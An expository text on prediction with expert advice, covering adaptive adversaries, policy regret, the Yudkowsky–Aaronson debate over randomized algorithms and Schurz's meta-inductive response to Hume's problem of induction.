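### Reacting to past guesses

An adaptive adversary gains nothing over an oblivious one in this game. The learner makes a new toss each round, so its probability of a mistake is |y − p|, whatever happened before. Its past guesses may influence the adversary's choices, but every game produces a single sequence of advice and answers. The learner's total loss on that sequence is the same as if the adversary had written it down beforehand, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst fixed sequence. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) shows that the same equivalence holds for expected regret with more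 than two possible answers.

The argument requires that p not depend on the learner's past tosses and that each toss be independent of the earlier ones. Suppose a learner always announces 1/2 but tosses its coin only once, before the game, and repeats that guess in every round. On any fixed sequence of 100 answers, it makes 50 mistakes on average. An adaptive adversary learns the toss from the first guess and makes every later guess wrong, which raises the average to 99.5.

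The proof also requires that the learner see the answer whatever it guessed. In games where the learner finds out only how its own choice performed, its later probabilities depend on its earlier tosses, and the proof no longer works. Gravin and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody knew whether adaptive adversaries were more powerful in such games.

### An adversary that sees the coin

In the running example, which has 16 experts, the best of whom makes at most ten mistakes, an adversary can contradict a deterministic learner's guess in each of 24 rounds. The adversary needs to know only the current guess, so it can do the same to a randomized learner if it sees the result of the coin flip. Against such an adversary, a learner that announces a probability of 1/2 in every round has a total loss of 12 but makes 24 mistakes.

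Therefore, no randomized learner can guarantee fewer mistakes against this adversary than the best deterministic learner can. Randomizing can even make the learner do worse. Suppose one of the 16 experts is perfect, 15 say 1, and one says 0. If the learner guesses 1, the adversary must eliminate 15 experts to make it wrong. If the learner copies a random expert and happens to guess 0, the adversary has to eliminate only one.

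### How far actual mistakes can stray

Against an oblivious or adaptive adversary, the number of wrong guesses stays close to the total loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

actual mistakes ≤ total loss + √((T/2) ln(1/δ)).

In each round, the difference between the actual and the expected number of mistakes has mean zero given the earlier rounds, and its possible values span a range of 1. Over many rounds these differences largely cancel, and the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality bounds their sum with high probability.

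| Rounds | Largest excess, with 99% probability | As a share of the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.2 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 152 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,517 | 0.15% |

The excess grows at the same rate as the regret and can be larger. With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge guarantees an expected regret of at most 118. A limit that holds for the actual regret with 99 per cent probability is 152 higher, at 270.

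If the learner can guarantee a total loss of at most L, and L is much smaller than T, a different inequality gives a smaller limit on the excess, √(2L ln(1/δ)) + 0.94 ln(1/δ). With L = 100 and T = 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 35 instead of 152.

These results help us judge whether it is fair to compare an expected number of mistakes with an actual count. In the earlier 24-round example, the adversary contradicts every prediction of a deterministic learner, which therefore makes 24 mistakes. A randomized learner that announces 1/2 in each round makes 12 on average. It makes 18 or more in about one game in 90, and all 24 in about one game in 17 million. The randomized learner may make more mistakes than expected, but this risk is too small to account for the difference between 12 and 24.

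### When guesses change later events

Regret bounds hold against adaptive adversaries, which react to the learner's guesses, but the bounds may not measure anything useful in that setting. Regret compares the learner with an expert on the sequence that actually occurred, and a learner that had followed that expert from the start would have faced a different sequence.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) illustrates the problem with an example in which a learner chooses among several options. All options lose 0 in round 1. The adversary picks an option y that the learner has a positive probability p of choosing in that round. If the learner chooses y, every option loses 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every option continues to lose 0.

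The learner's regret is zero in both cases, because all options have the same loss in each round. But it loses p(T − 1) on average, and would have lost nothing if it had committed to any option other than y. A learner could even achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into punishing every option equally, which Arora and colleagues describe as merely learning "how to make its competitors look bad".

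They propose *policy regret* as a better measure. Let f_t(x₁, ..., x_t) be the loss in round t after the choices x₁ to x_t, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the learner's actual choices. Then

policy regret = the expected value of Σ f_t(X₁, ..., X_t) − the smallest value, over all options y, of Σ f_t(y, ..., y).

We now compare the learner's losses with those that would have followed if it had chosen y in every round. The resulting regret is the same as ordinary regret when the adversary is oblivious, as in rain forecasting, where the forecasts don't affect the weather.

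The example also proves that no learner can keep its policy regret small compared with T against every adaptive adversary. With two options, the adversary can pick one that the learner chooses in the first round with probability at least 1/2, which forces a policy regret of at least (T − 1)/2. Gravin and colleagues give this as their reason for using ordinary regret.

However, small policy regret is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m choices. Arora and colleagues have the learner stick with each choice for a batch of τ rounds and treat the batch as one round, whose loss is the average over the batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current option, so it behaves as it would if the learner had always chosen that option. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

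τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term, which accounts for the start of each batch, but give the learner fewer opportunities to learn. If the learner uses Hedge with two options over a million rounds, and m = 1, batches of 200 rounds limit the policy regret to about 13,500, or 1.4 per cent of the number of rounds.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) compares the best possible policy regret against different kinds of adversary when the learner sees the losses of all options.

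| What the loss in a round depends on | Best policy regret grows roughly as |
|---|---|
| The current choice | √T |
| The current choice, plus a fixed charge for switching | √T |
| The current choice and a fixed number (at least two) of earlier ones | T^(2/3) |
| All choices so far | T |

A small investor who holds one stock at a time does not affect prices, so the first row applies. If the broker charges a commission on each trade, the second row applies. The lower bound in the third row holds only if the range of the losses can drift slowly over time.

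*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive. Policy regret is still used for such adversaries, for example in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026).

### Yudkowsky's objection to randomizing

In a 2008 blog post with the same title as Littlestone and Warmuth's paper, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that adding noise to an algorithm should never improve it, except against an opponent who can predict its moves. Weighted majority looks like a counterexample because, with β = 1/2, randomizing lowers the bound from 2.41(k + log₂ n) to 1.39k + 2 ln n.

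He first shows that the randomized version doesn't learn more. Both versions see the same answers and give the experts the same weights, because an expert's weight does not depend on what the learner guesses. The only difference is that the randomized version sometimes goes against its own best guess.

Yudkowsky attributes the better bound to the assumption that the adversary cannot see the learner's random bits. Suppose a quantum device generates these bits and gives one copy to the learner and another to the adversary. The learner makes the same guesses as it would if the adversary had no copy, but its improved guarantee no longer holds. In his view, the improvement came from an arbitrary rule that the adversary may foresee deterministic guesses but not random ones, rather than from better predictions.

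He also points out how adversarial the environment must be for the learner to do as badly as the deterministic bound allows. Experts holding barely more than half the weight must be wrong whenever the learner errs, and no expert can be wrong when the learner is right. The learner then gets as little information as possible from every round.

Finally, he objects to ranking algorithms by their upper bounds. Suppose we can prove that algorithm X never makes more than 1,000 errors and that Y never makes more than 100. X may still be better. Someone could later prove that X never makes more than 90 errors, and in practice both might make eight.

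Yudkowsky draws from this the testable prediction that the deterministic version should make fewer mistakes on real problems, where the environment is usually not an "adversarial telepath", provided that some of the experts do better than chance. He accepts that randomizing makes sense in cryptography, or in rock, paper, scissors against a cleverer player who knows your method, because the noise prevents the opponent from using their intelligence, even though it does not make the player who randomizes any cleverer.

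### What randomizing costs on ordinary data

A calculation supports the prediction. Suppose experts with 3/4 of the weight agree, and majorities of this size are right 75 per cent of the time. A learner that follows the majority errs 25 per cent of the time, while one that chooses each prediction with probability equal to the weight behind it errs with probability 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent.

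More generally, if a majority with share r of the weight is right with probability q, matching the weights adds (2q − 1)(1 − r) expected mistakes per round compared with following the majority. This difference is positive whenever q is above one half. Vovk's rule randomizes less, and at β = 1/2 it can reduce the error rate to 34 per cent.

Matching the weights may add few mistakes over a whole game, because the weights do not stay at 3/4 for long. Suppose two experts always disagree and one of them is right 75 per cent of the time. With β = 1/2, the better expert soon has nearly all the weight, and matching the weights adds about 0.6 mistakes, however long the game lasts. If the learner instead tunes its learning rate for 10,000 rounds, the weights change more slowly, and matching them adds about 29 mistakes to the roughly 2,500 that the deterministic version makes.

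Randomizing increases the error rate more when many experts are equally good and err independently. With 15 such experts, each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote errs in about 21 per cent of rounds, while a learner that follows an expert chosen uniformly at random errs in 40 per cent.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post simulated independent experts and found that the randomized version did worse on average, as predicted. Both versions made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allow, but more than a vote with the best possible weights. Weighted majority eventually puts almost all its weight on the single best expert, which wastes the independent evidence of the others. For example, if three independent experts are right 75, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, the best one errs in 25 per cent of rounds and a simple vote in only 19.5 per cent. (Another commenter noted that testing an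 algorithm on random data is itself a randomized method.)

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Yudkowsky is right that two upper bounds cannot show which algorithm is better. A commenter replied that settling this would require a lower bound for deterministic learners. The example of the two opposed experts gives such a bound, because it forces 2k + 1 mistakes. So nobody can improve the deterministic guarantee to match the randomized one in the way Yudkowsky imagined for X and Y.

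Filmus and colleagues derived the optimal guarantees for deterministic and randomized learners. When k is much larger than log₂ n, the best deterministic guarantee is nearly twice the best randomized one. In the running example, the best deterministic guarantee is at least 24 and the best randomized one is at most 15.3.

Another commenter claimed that a different derivation gives the deterministic version the same bound as the randomized one, under weak assumptions about the experts. The deterministic learner errs only in rounds where at least half the weight is on wrong experts, while the randomized learner's total loss is the sum, over all rounds, of the share of the weight on wrong experts. The deterministic learner's number of mistakes is often smaller than that sum. But any assumption that guarantees this must exclude the sequences in the lower bound, where the wrong share is repeatedly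 just over one half.

The lower bounds concern the worst sequence for each learner, so they do not refute Yudkowsky's prediction about ordinary data. They do show that tighter proofs could not remove the difference between the guarantees.

### Worst cases without an enemy

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps if we know the probability distribution of the inputs, but he gave an example in which it helps in the worst case. Exactly n/4 of the bits in a string of n bits are ones, and the task is to find out whether they are all in the left half or all in the right half. Any deterministic method may have to look at n/4 + 1 bits, which is 250,001 for a string of a million. Looking at random bits finds a 1 in four tries on average, whatever the length of the string, and the position of that 1 gives the answer with certainty.

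Some commenters objected that Aaronson was comparing a worst case with an average, but the average is over the method's own random choices, and it is four for every possible string. One commenter proposed a deterministic method that alternates between the two halves. It does about as well on average over all strings, but someone who knows the method can construct a string on which it is slow.

Aaronson explained that computer scientists plan for the worst input because they do not presume to know which inputs the environment will supply, not because they think the world is out to get us. Yudkowsky replied that once you know your probability distribution, you should optimize for it. If an environment has too much structure to pass for random, it probably has enough to be worth exploiting. Aaronson called knowing the distribution "an enormous 'once'", since programmers usually have only a vague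 idea of what a typical input will be.

Jacob Steinhardt (2014), in *The Power of Noise*, takes Aaronson's side and describes the dispute as one about Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent should assign probabilities to everything it is uncertain about. He accepts that such an agent never needs to randomize, but argues that people should sometimes use other methods. Several of his arguments apply to expert advice:

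- You don't need to face a superintelligence to benefit from randomizing. Anyone who is better than you at rock, paper, scissors will do.
- Software components should work in many different programs. If a component works only for inputs from a certain distribution, nobody can check this requirement from a single input, and every program that uses the component has to take the requirement into account. A guarantee for all inputs avoids this.
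- In a clinical trial, random assignment protects against differences between patients that the researchers have not thought of.

Commenters disputed the last example, arguing that researchers can balance the groups on every characteristic they know to matter, which may work better than chance with small samples. Others answered that sorting people by one characteristic can accidentally sort them by another that nobody has considered.

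Steinhardt also cites a question that was open when he wrote, whether every problem that a randomized algorithm can solve quickly also has a fast deterministic solution. Most experts expect the answer to be yes. But this question is about computing time, while in the guessing game randomized learners have a proven advantage even over deterministic learners with unlimited computing power.

Yudkowsky replied to Steinhardt that once a random bit has come out as 1, he wants to analyse it like any other 1, and that its origin should not matter unless an adversary could have read or predicted it. This is correct for a single game on a fixed sequence, where a wrong guess adds the same loss whether a coin or a formula produced it. But a worst-case guarantee covers many possible sequences, and some may be bad for a particular deterministic learner even though nobody chose them for that reason.

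Suppose expert A always predicts 1, expert B always predicts 0, and the answers alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Weighted majority with β = 1/2, breaking ties in favour of 1, predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so it makes 100 mistakes in 100 rounds, while each expert makes 50. The randomized version makes about 58 in expectation. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a similar alternating pattern to show that always following the expert with the best record can fail.

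### Where the two sides agree

Both sides can accept the following two statements:

1. For any fixed probability distribution over sequences, some deterministic learner does at least as well as every randomized one.
2. For every deterministic learner, there is a sequence on which it does much worse than the best randomized learner does on any sequence.

The first holds because a fixed distribution gives the next answer a definite probability in every round, so announcing the more likely answer outright minimizes the expected loss, as in the rain example of the first section. The second follows from the lower bounds above.

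The statements are compatible because the best deterministic learner depends on the distribution. For example, two experts might disagree in every one of 100 rounds. If fair coin tosses decide the answers, every learner, deterministic or randomized, makes 50 mistakes on average and has an average regret of 3.98. But for each deterministic learner, there is a sequence of answers on which it errs in every round, so its regret is at least 50. The optimal randomized learner's expected regret is at most 3.98 on every sequence.

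The first statement also requires that the distribution not depend on the learner. If the source of the answers can predict a deterministic learner's guesses, changing the learner changes the answers. Even a strict Bayesian may then prefer to randomize, and Yudkowsky allows for this case.

### Ignorance as an opponent

The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody is trying to defeat the learner but it doesn't know what the sequence will be like. Yudkowsky would assign probabilities and look for structure. In the alternating example, he could add an expert who predicts alternation. A randomized learner can add the same expert, with slightly higher regret, and can give more starting weight to the patterns it considers more likely. Neither approach can cover every pattern in advance.

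Peter de Blanc and Wei Dai, two other commenters, argued that a Bayesian should worry about bad sequences even without an adversary. Many Bayesians favour a prior that gives more probability to things with short descriptions. The worst input for a simple algorithm has a short description, "the worst input for this algorithm", so its probability is too large to ignore. The simplest form of quicksort, a common sorting method, is slow on lists that are already in order, which often occur in practice. Dai concluded that a deterministic algorithm can meet its worst case by accident, while a randomized one would meet its worst case only if a malicious superintelligence arranged it.

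A later commenter applied the same point to mathematics. Suppose we check a few statements from a long list of mathematical statements to estimate what share of the list is true. A regular sample, such as every tenth statement, may line up with a pattern in the list, while a random sample is reliable whatever the pattern. The commenter said the term "adversarial telepath" has lost its meaning if it covers even mathematics.

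Randomizing can be worthwhile even if a bad sequence is unlikely. In the game with two opposed experts and 10,000 rounds, the randomized version, which matches the weights, makes about 29 more mistakes than the deterministic version on the ordinary data described above. If the answers contradict the deterministic version in every round, it makes 10,000 mistakes, while the randomized version makes at most 5,059 in expectation. The randomized version is therefore the better of the two if the probability of such a sequence is above roughly 0.6 per cent. Yudkowsky would have the learner estimate that probability and act on it, whereas Aaronson would rather have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the estimate.

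## Meta-induction: expert advice as an answer to Hume's problem

The regret bounds hold for every sequence, whether or not the future resembles the past. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses this fact to answer David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies us in expecting observed patterns to continue.

The obvious argument for induction, the practice of projecting observed patterns into the future, is circular, because induction's success so far is a reason to rely on it tomorrow only if past success is a guide to future success. Wesley Salmon noted in 1957 that the same reasoning supports counter-induction, a method that predicts the opposite of what induction predicts. Counter-induction has failed so far, so a counter-inductivist should expect it to succeed from now on.

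Probabilities alone do not solve Hume's problem. Someone who considers all sequences of zeros and ones equally likely gives another 1 a probability of 1/2 even after a thousand ones in a row. With other starting probabilities, this person could learn from the run, but choosing them already assumes something about how the sequence will continue.

### Reichenbach's attempt

In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction is the best method available, even if nobody can show that it is reliable. His rule is to assume that each kind of event will occur as often in the long run as it has so far. If that frequency converges to a limit, the rule's estimates approach it. If there is no limit, Reichenbach argued, no method can succeed, so the inductivist loses nothing by using induction.

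However, a sequence can be predictable without having a limiting frequency. One example is a single 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The share of ones keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but someone who knows the pattern can predict every term. A clairvoyant could also succeed where the rule fails. According to Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach replied that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's record and expect it to continue. Reichenbach never worked out a strategy that does this.

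### The a priori step: matching the best expert

Schurz proposed an answer to Hume's problem in *The Meta-Inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008) and developed it in the book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). He distinguishes ordinary induction, which is applied to events, from *meta-induction*, which is applied to methods of prediction. The experts are all the methods whose predictions and track records the learner can access. They may include weather models, astrologers and self-declared clairvoyants, and the learner need not understand how any of them works.

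The learner announces a weighted average of their predictions. In the 2008 version, each expert's weight is the learner's regret relative to that expert, or zero if the expert has done no better than the learner. The theorem behind this version is Corollary 2.1 in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook. It covers every loss function with values between 0 and 1 that is convex, meaning that the average of several predictions never loses more than those predictions lose on average. For n experts, every sequence of answers and every number of rounds T,

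learner's average loss ≤ best expert's average loss + √(n/T).

The proof bounds the total of the squared positive regrets. Suppose the regret relative to expert i is R_i before a round and changes by r_i during it. The total then grows by at most 2 Σ R_i r_i + Σ r_i², where the first sum covers only experts with positive R_i. Those R_i are the weights, so by convexity the first sum cannot be positive. Each r_i lies between −1 and 1, so the second sum is at most n. After T rounds the total is therefore at most nT, so no regret can exceed √(nT).

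The 2019 book uses exponential weights, as Hedge does, with a learning rate that falls over time. Its Theorem 6.9 leads to a bound in which 1.77√((ln n)/T) replaces √(n/T). After 10,000 rounds with 16 experts, this bound limits the learner's average loss to 0.029 above the best expert's, compared with 0.04 for the earlier version. With 1,000 experts, the limits are 0.047 and 0.32.

Some natural ways of rewarding success do not have this property. Suppose expert A is always right, expert B is right half the time, and the learner weights them by their success rates. A then has about two thirds of the weight and B one third, so the learner loses about 1/3 whenever B errs, and continues to lose an average of about 1/6 per round indefinitely. A learner that uses the 2008 weights loses 1/2 when the experts first disagree and nothing afterwards, because B's weight is then zero.

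The guarantee is of *optimality*, so if every accessible method does badly, the learner does too. Schurz accepts this because in some possible worlds no method succeeds, so nobody can prove in advance that any method is reliable.

### The empirical step: the record so far

The theorem is not about ordinary induction, so Schurz adds an observation about our world. In many fields some inductive method has been much more successful than every non-inductive one, but no non-inductive method has been much more successful than all inductive ones in any field. A learner who weights methods by their success will therefore favour ordinary induction at present. Schurz argues that this use of past success is not circular, because the theorem justifies it without assuming anything about the future.

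The conclusion could change with the evidence. If a clairvoyant started to outperform science, the learner would shift its weight to the clairvoyant. J. Brian Pitts, who defends religious prophecy, argues that believers have long reasoned this way, and gives the example of King Croesus testing the Greek oracles. Schurz (2023, *In Search for Optimal Methods*) agrees that nobody can rule out prophecy in advance, but rejects it because he knows of no successful prophecy or miracle that several independent witnesses have documented.

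### Yes-or-no predictions

A learner that must guess 0 or 1 cannot predict an average, and it cannot guarantee low regret against the two opposed experts from the first section. Schurz considers two remedies.

The learner can randomize, but its expected mistakes then stay within the bound only if the answer does not depend on the current coin toss. This excludes an adversary who sees the toss before choosing the answer. Schurz rejects this condition in a solution to Hume's problem because it is an assumption about the world.

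His own remedy is a group of k forecasters who use the same weights and split their guesses between 1 and 0 to match the weighted average as closely as possible. If the weighted average is 0.64 and there are ten forecasters, six guess 1 and four guess 0. Their average loss is 0.4 if the answer is 1 and 0.6 if it is 0, whereas a learner that announced 0.64 would lose 0.36 or 0.64. Rounding adds at most 1/(2k) per round to the group's average loss, which is 0.05 for ten forecasters and 0.005 for a hundred. The adversary may see every guess before it answers, and the remedy needs no independence assumption because the group's average loss depends only on how many members guess 1.

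However, the guarantee covers only the group's average. An adversary can contradict the same member in every round, so that member is always wrong. A person acting on a single guess must decide which member to follow, and choosing one at random brings back the assumption that the world does not react to the choice.

Sterkenburg regards the group as an imperfect simulation of a learner that announces probabilities, and would rather let the learner announce them directly. Doing so also removes the need for independence and, under squared loss, allows a regret bound that does not grow with the length of the game.

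Schurz also says that a weighted majority method, which he takes from Ronald Ortner, achieves an equally good bound without randomizing or using a group. The example of the two opposed experts shows that this is impossible if the learner must guess 0 or 1. Such a bound can hold only if the learner announces a probability p and its loss is |y − p|, where y is the outcome.

### Infinitely many methods

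Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?*, objects that meta-induction fails with infinitely many predictors. A large finite pool shows the difficulty. If the pool has a different expert for each of the 2^T possible sequences of T answers, one of them is always perfect. When fair coin tosses decide the answers, the learner still expects to make T/2 mistakes, so its expected average regret is 1/2 however large T is.

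Schurz replies that people can only ever follow finitely many methods, and that a method nobody can access is irrelevant to anyone's choice. He has also extended the theorem to pools that grow without limit, as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The example shows why some such condition is needed. The bound contains the ratio (ln n)/T, which stays at ln 2 if n doubles every round.

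Sterkenburg thinks the choice of pool remains a serious problem even if the pool is finite. Doing as well as the best expert matters only if the experts are a fair selection of the methods the learner could have used instead, and people may propose new methods at any time.

### From the long run to the next prediction

Long-run optimality doesn't determine what to predict now. Sterkenburg points out that we can replace an optimal learner's first million predictions with anything we like, and the resulting learner will still be optimal in the long run. If long-run optimality were enough to justify a prediction, every prediction would be justified. The argument therefore needs the bounds for finite T, which exclude learners that do arbitrarily badly at the start.

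It also requires ordinary induction to have a large lead. Suppose ordinary induction is one of 16 experts and the learner uses the exponential weights of the 2019 book. If ordinary induction has made ten fewer mistakes than each of its rivals over 1,000 rounds, it has only 23 per cent of the weight, and the rivals can outvote it if they agree. With a lead of 50 mistakes it has 99 per cent, and the learner's prediction is almost the same as that of ordinary induction. Sterkenburg leaves open whether the actual record of science is good enough.

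Even then, Sterkenburg thinks the argument justifies following ordinary induction only "for now", because the record could change and the learner would then favour something else. Sterkenburg still considers this an important result, possibly the closest anyone can get to a justification of induction.

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, divides this objection into two parts. He does not mind that the justification depends on present evidence, since every scientific theory does too. He is more concerned by the charge that it covers only the next event, because people also use induction to draw general conclusions, such as that all ravens are black.

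Schurz's answer is to test the methods on many prediction tasks, including events far in the future and the same kinds of events in a different order. Scientists can test long-range predictions without waiting by "predicting" past events such as ice ages, which come about 100,000 years apart, provided that nobody used those events to design the methods. He then asks whether the learner's combined forecast is roughly *exchangeable*, meaning that it depends on how often each outcome has occurred but not on the order.

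The pool must include a method that predicts that observed frequencies will continue and, for each outcome, a method that always gives that outcome a high probability. If an event is rare now but will be common in fifty years, different constant methods will do well at different distances into the future, and the combined forecast will not be exchangeable. Schurz argues that if the combined forecast is exchangeable in all the tests, a person who has to act on some probabilities is justified in believing that the frequencies are stable.

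This extends only as far into the future as the tests can measure, which may be a very long time but is always finite. Schurz concedes that a law meant to hold for all time, such as "salt dissolves in water", requires a further inference to the best explanation, whose justification is disputed.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that no method of prediction is better than any other. Suppose we count every possible sequence of answers in the yes-or-no game equally. Of the sequences that begin 1, 1, 1, half continue with 1 and half with 0, so induction and counter-induction do equally well on average. The same split follows any other beginning, so all learners do equally well on average.

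Schurz, however, proves that his learner does at least as well in the long run as certain other methods in every possible world, and better in some. These methods include all those that copy a single expert in each round. The two results are compatible because counting all sequences equally is the same as treating the answers as fair coin tosses. The worlds in which his learner does better are infinite in number, but their total probability is then zero. Schurz objects to ruling these worlds out from the start, since they are the only ones in which an intelligent method could succeed.

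Over a finite number of rounds, any gain on some sequences must be balanced by losses on others. Schurz accepts this but argues that his learner distributes its losses well, because it predicts well whenever some expert has found a pattern and can limit its losses when there is none. For example, if one of 16 experts always predicts 1/2, the learner's total loss over 10,000 rounds is at most about 5,295, whereas a method that always guesses the more frequent answer so far can err in every round.

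Wolpert replies that the theorems do not depend on treating all sequences as equally likely, because a similar result holds if we average over all possible probability distributions. Schurz answers that an even average over distributions amounts to the same assumption one level up. This is right if the average covers every distribution over sequences, because by symmetry each sequence then has the same average probability. But it fails in his example of coins with unknown bias. Under an even average over all biases, the first toss has a probability of 1/2 of being a 1, but after ten 1s in a row the next toss has a probability of 11/12 of being a 1.

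Wolpert also compares a meta-inductive method with one that does the reverse, and shows that each outperforms the other under equally many distributions. Schurz agrees, but points out that his theorem covers only rivals whose predictions the meta-inductive method can access. Once it can access the reverse method's predictions, it adds that method to its pool and does nearly as well whenever the reverse method is best.

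### Methods that agree with induction until tomorrow

*Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) accepts the mathematics but disputes the empirical step. To check the record of ordinary induction, we first have to say which methods count as inductive. Sterkenburg simply identifies induction with scientific method. Schurz and Paul Thorn turned to John Norton's theory that which inductions are good in a field depends on facts about that field.

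Bakshi replies that Norton's theory and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms the same kind of crystals as barium chloride. On Norton's theory, this inference was good from the start because known facts about crystals supported it, but it did not yet have the record of success that meta-induction requires.

Bakshi's other problem goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose one method has always agreed with ordinary induction but will predict the opposite tomorrow. The two methods have the same record, so the learner must give them the same weight. If they are the only two experts, the learner predicts 1/2. Bakshi concludes that the argument cannot justify ordinary induction even for now.

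Schurz had already answered a version of this problem raised by Tomoji Shogenji. Schurz's empirical claim concerns methods people have actually used, and nobody uses methods like these. He also shows that a learner can match every method that switches between a given set of basic ones by tracking only the basic ones, provided that the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With two basic methods and at most three switches in 1,000 rounds, there are about 332 million such switching methods, but the natural logarithm of that number is under 20.

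Switching has to be limited, because no learner can keep up with methods that may switch in every round. If the basic methods disagree, one of their combinations is always right. But the result concerns regret over many rounds, and does not show that a switch tomorrow is less likely than no switch. Shogenji had hoped to show that a switch is less likely by including methods with every possible switching date, since only one of them switches tomorrow. Schurz replied that if methods may switch any number of times, exactly half of them predict 1 tomorrow and half predict 0.

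Schurz's book also suggests choosing methods for the pool partly by their simplicity, which would exclude the switching methods. Bakshi objects that excluding a method from the start means assuming it will not turn out to be right, which is itself an inductive assumption. The regret theorem cannot settle this dispute, because it applies to whatever pool the learner starts with.
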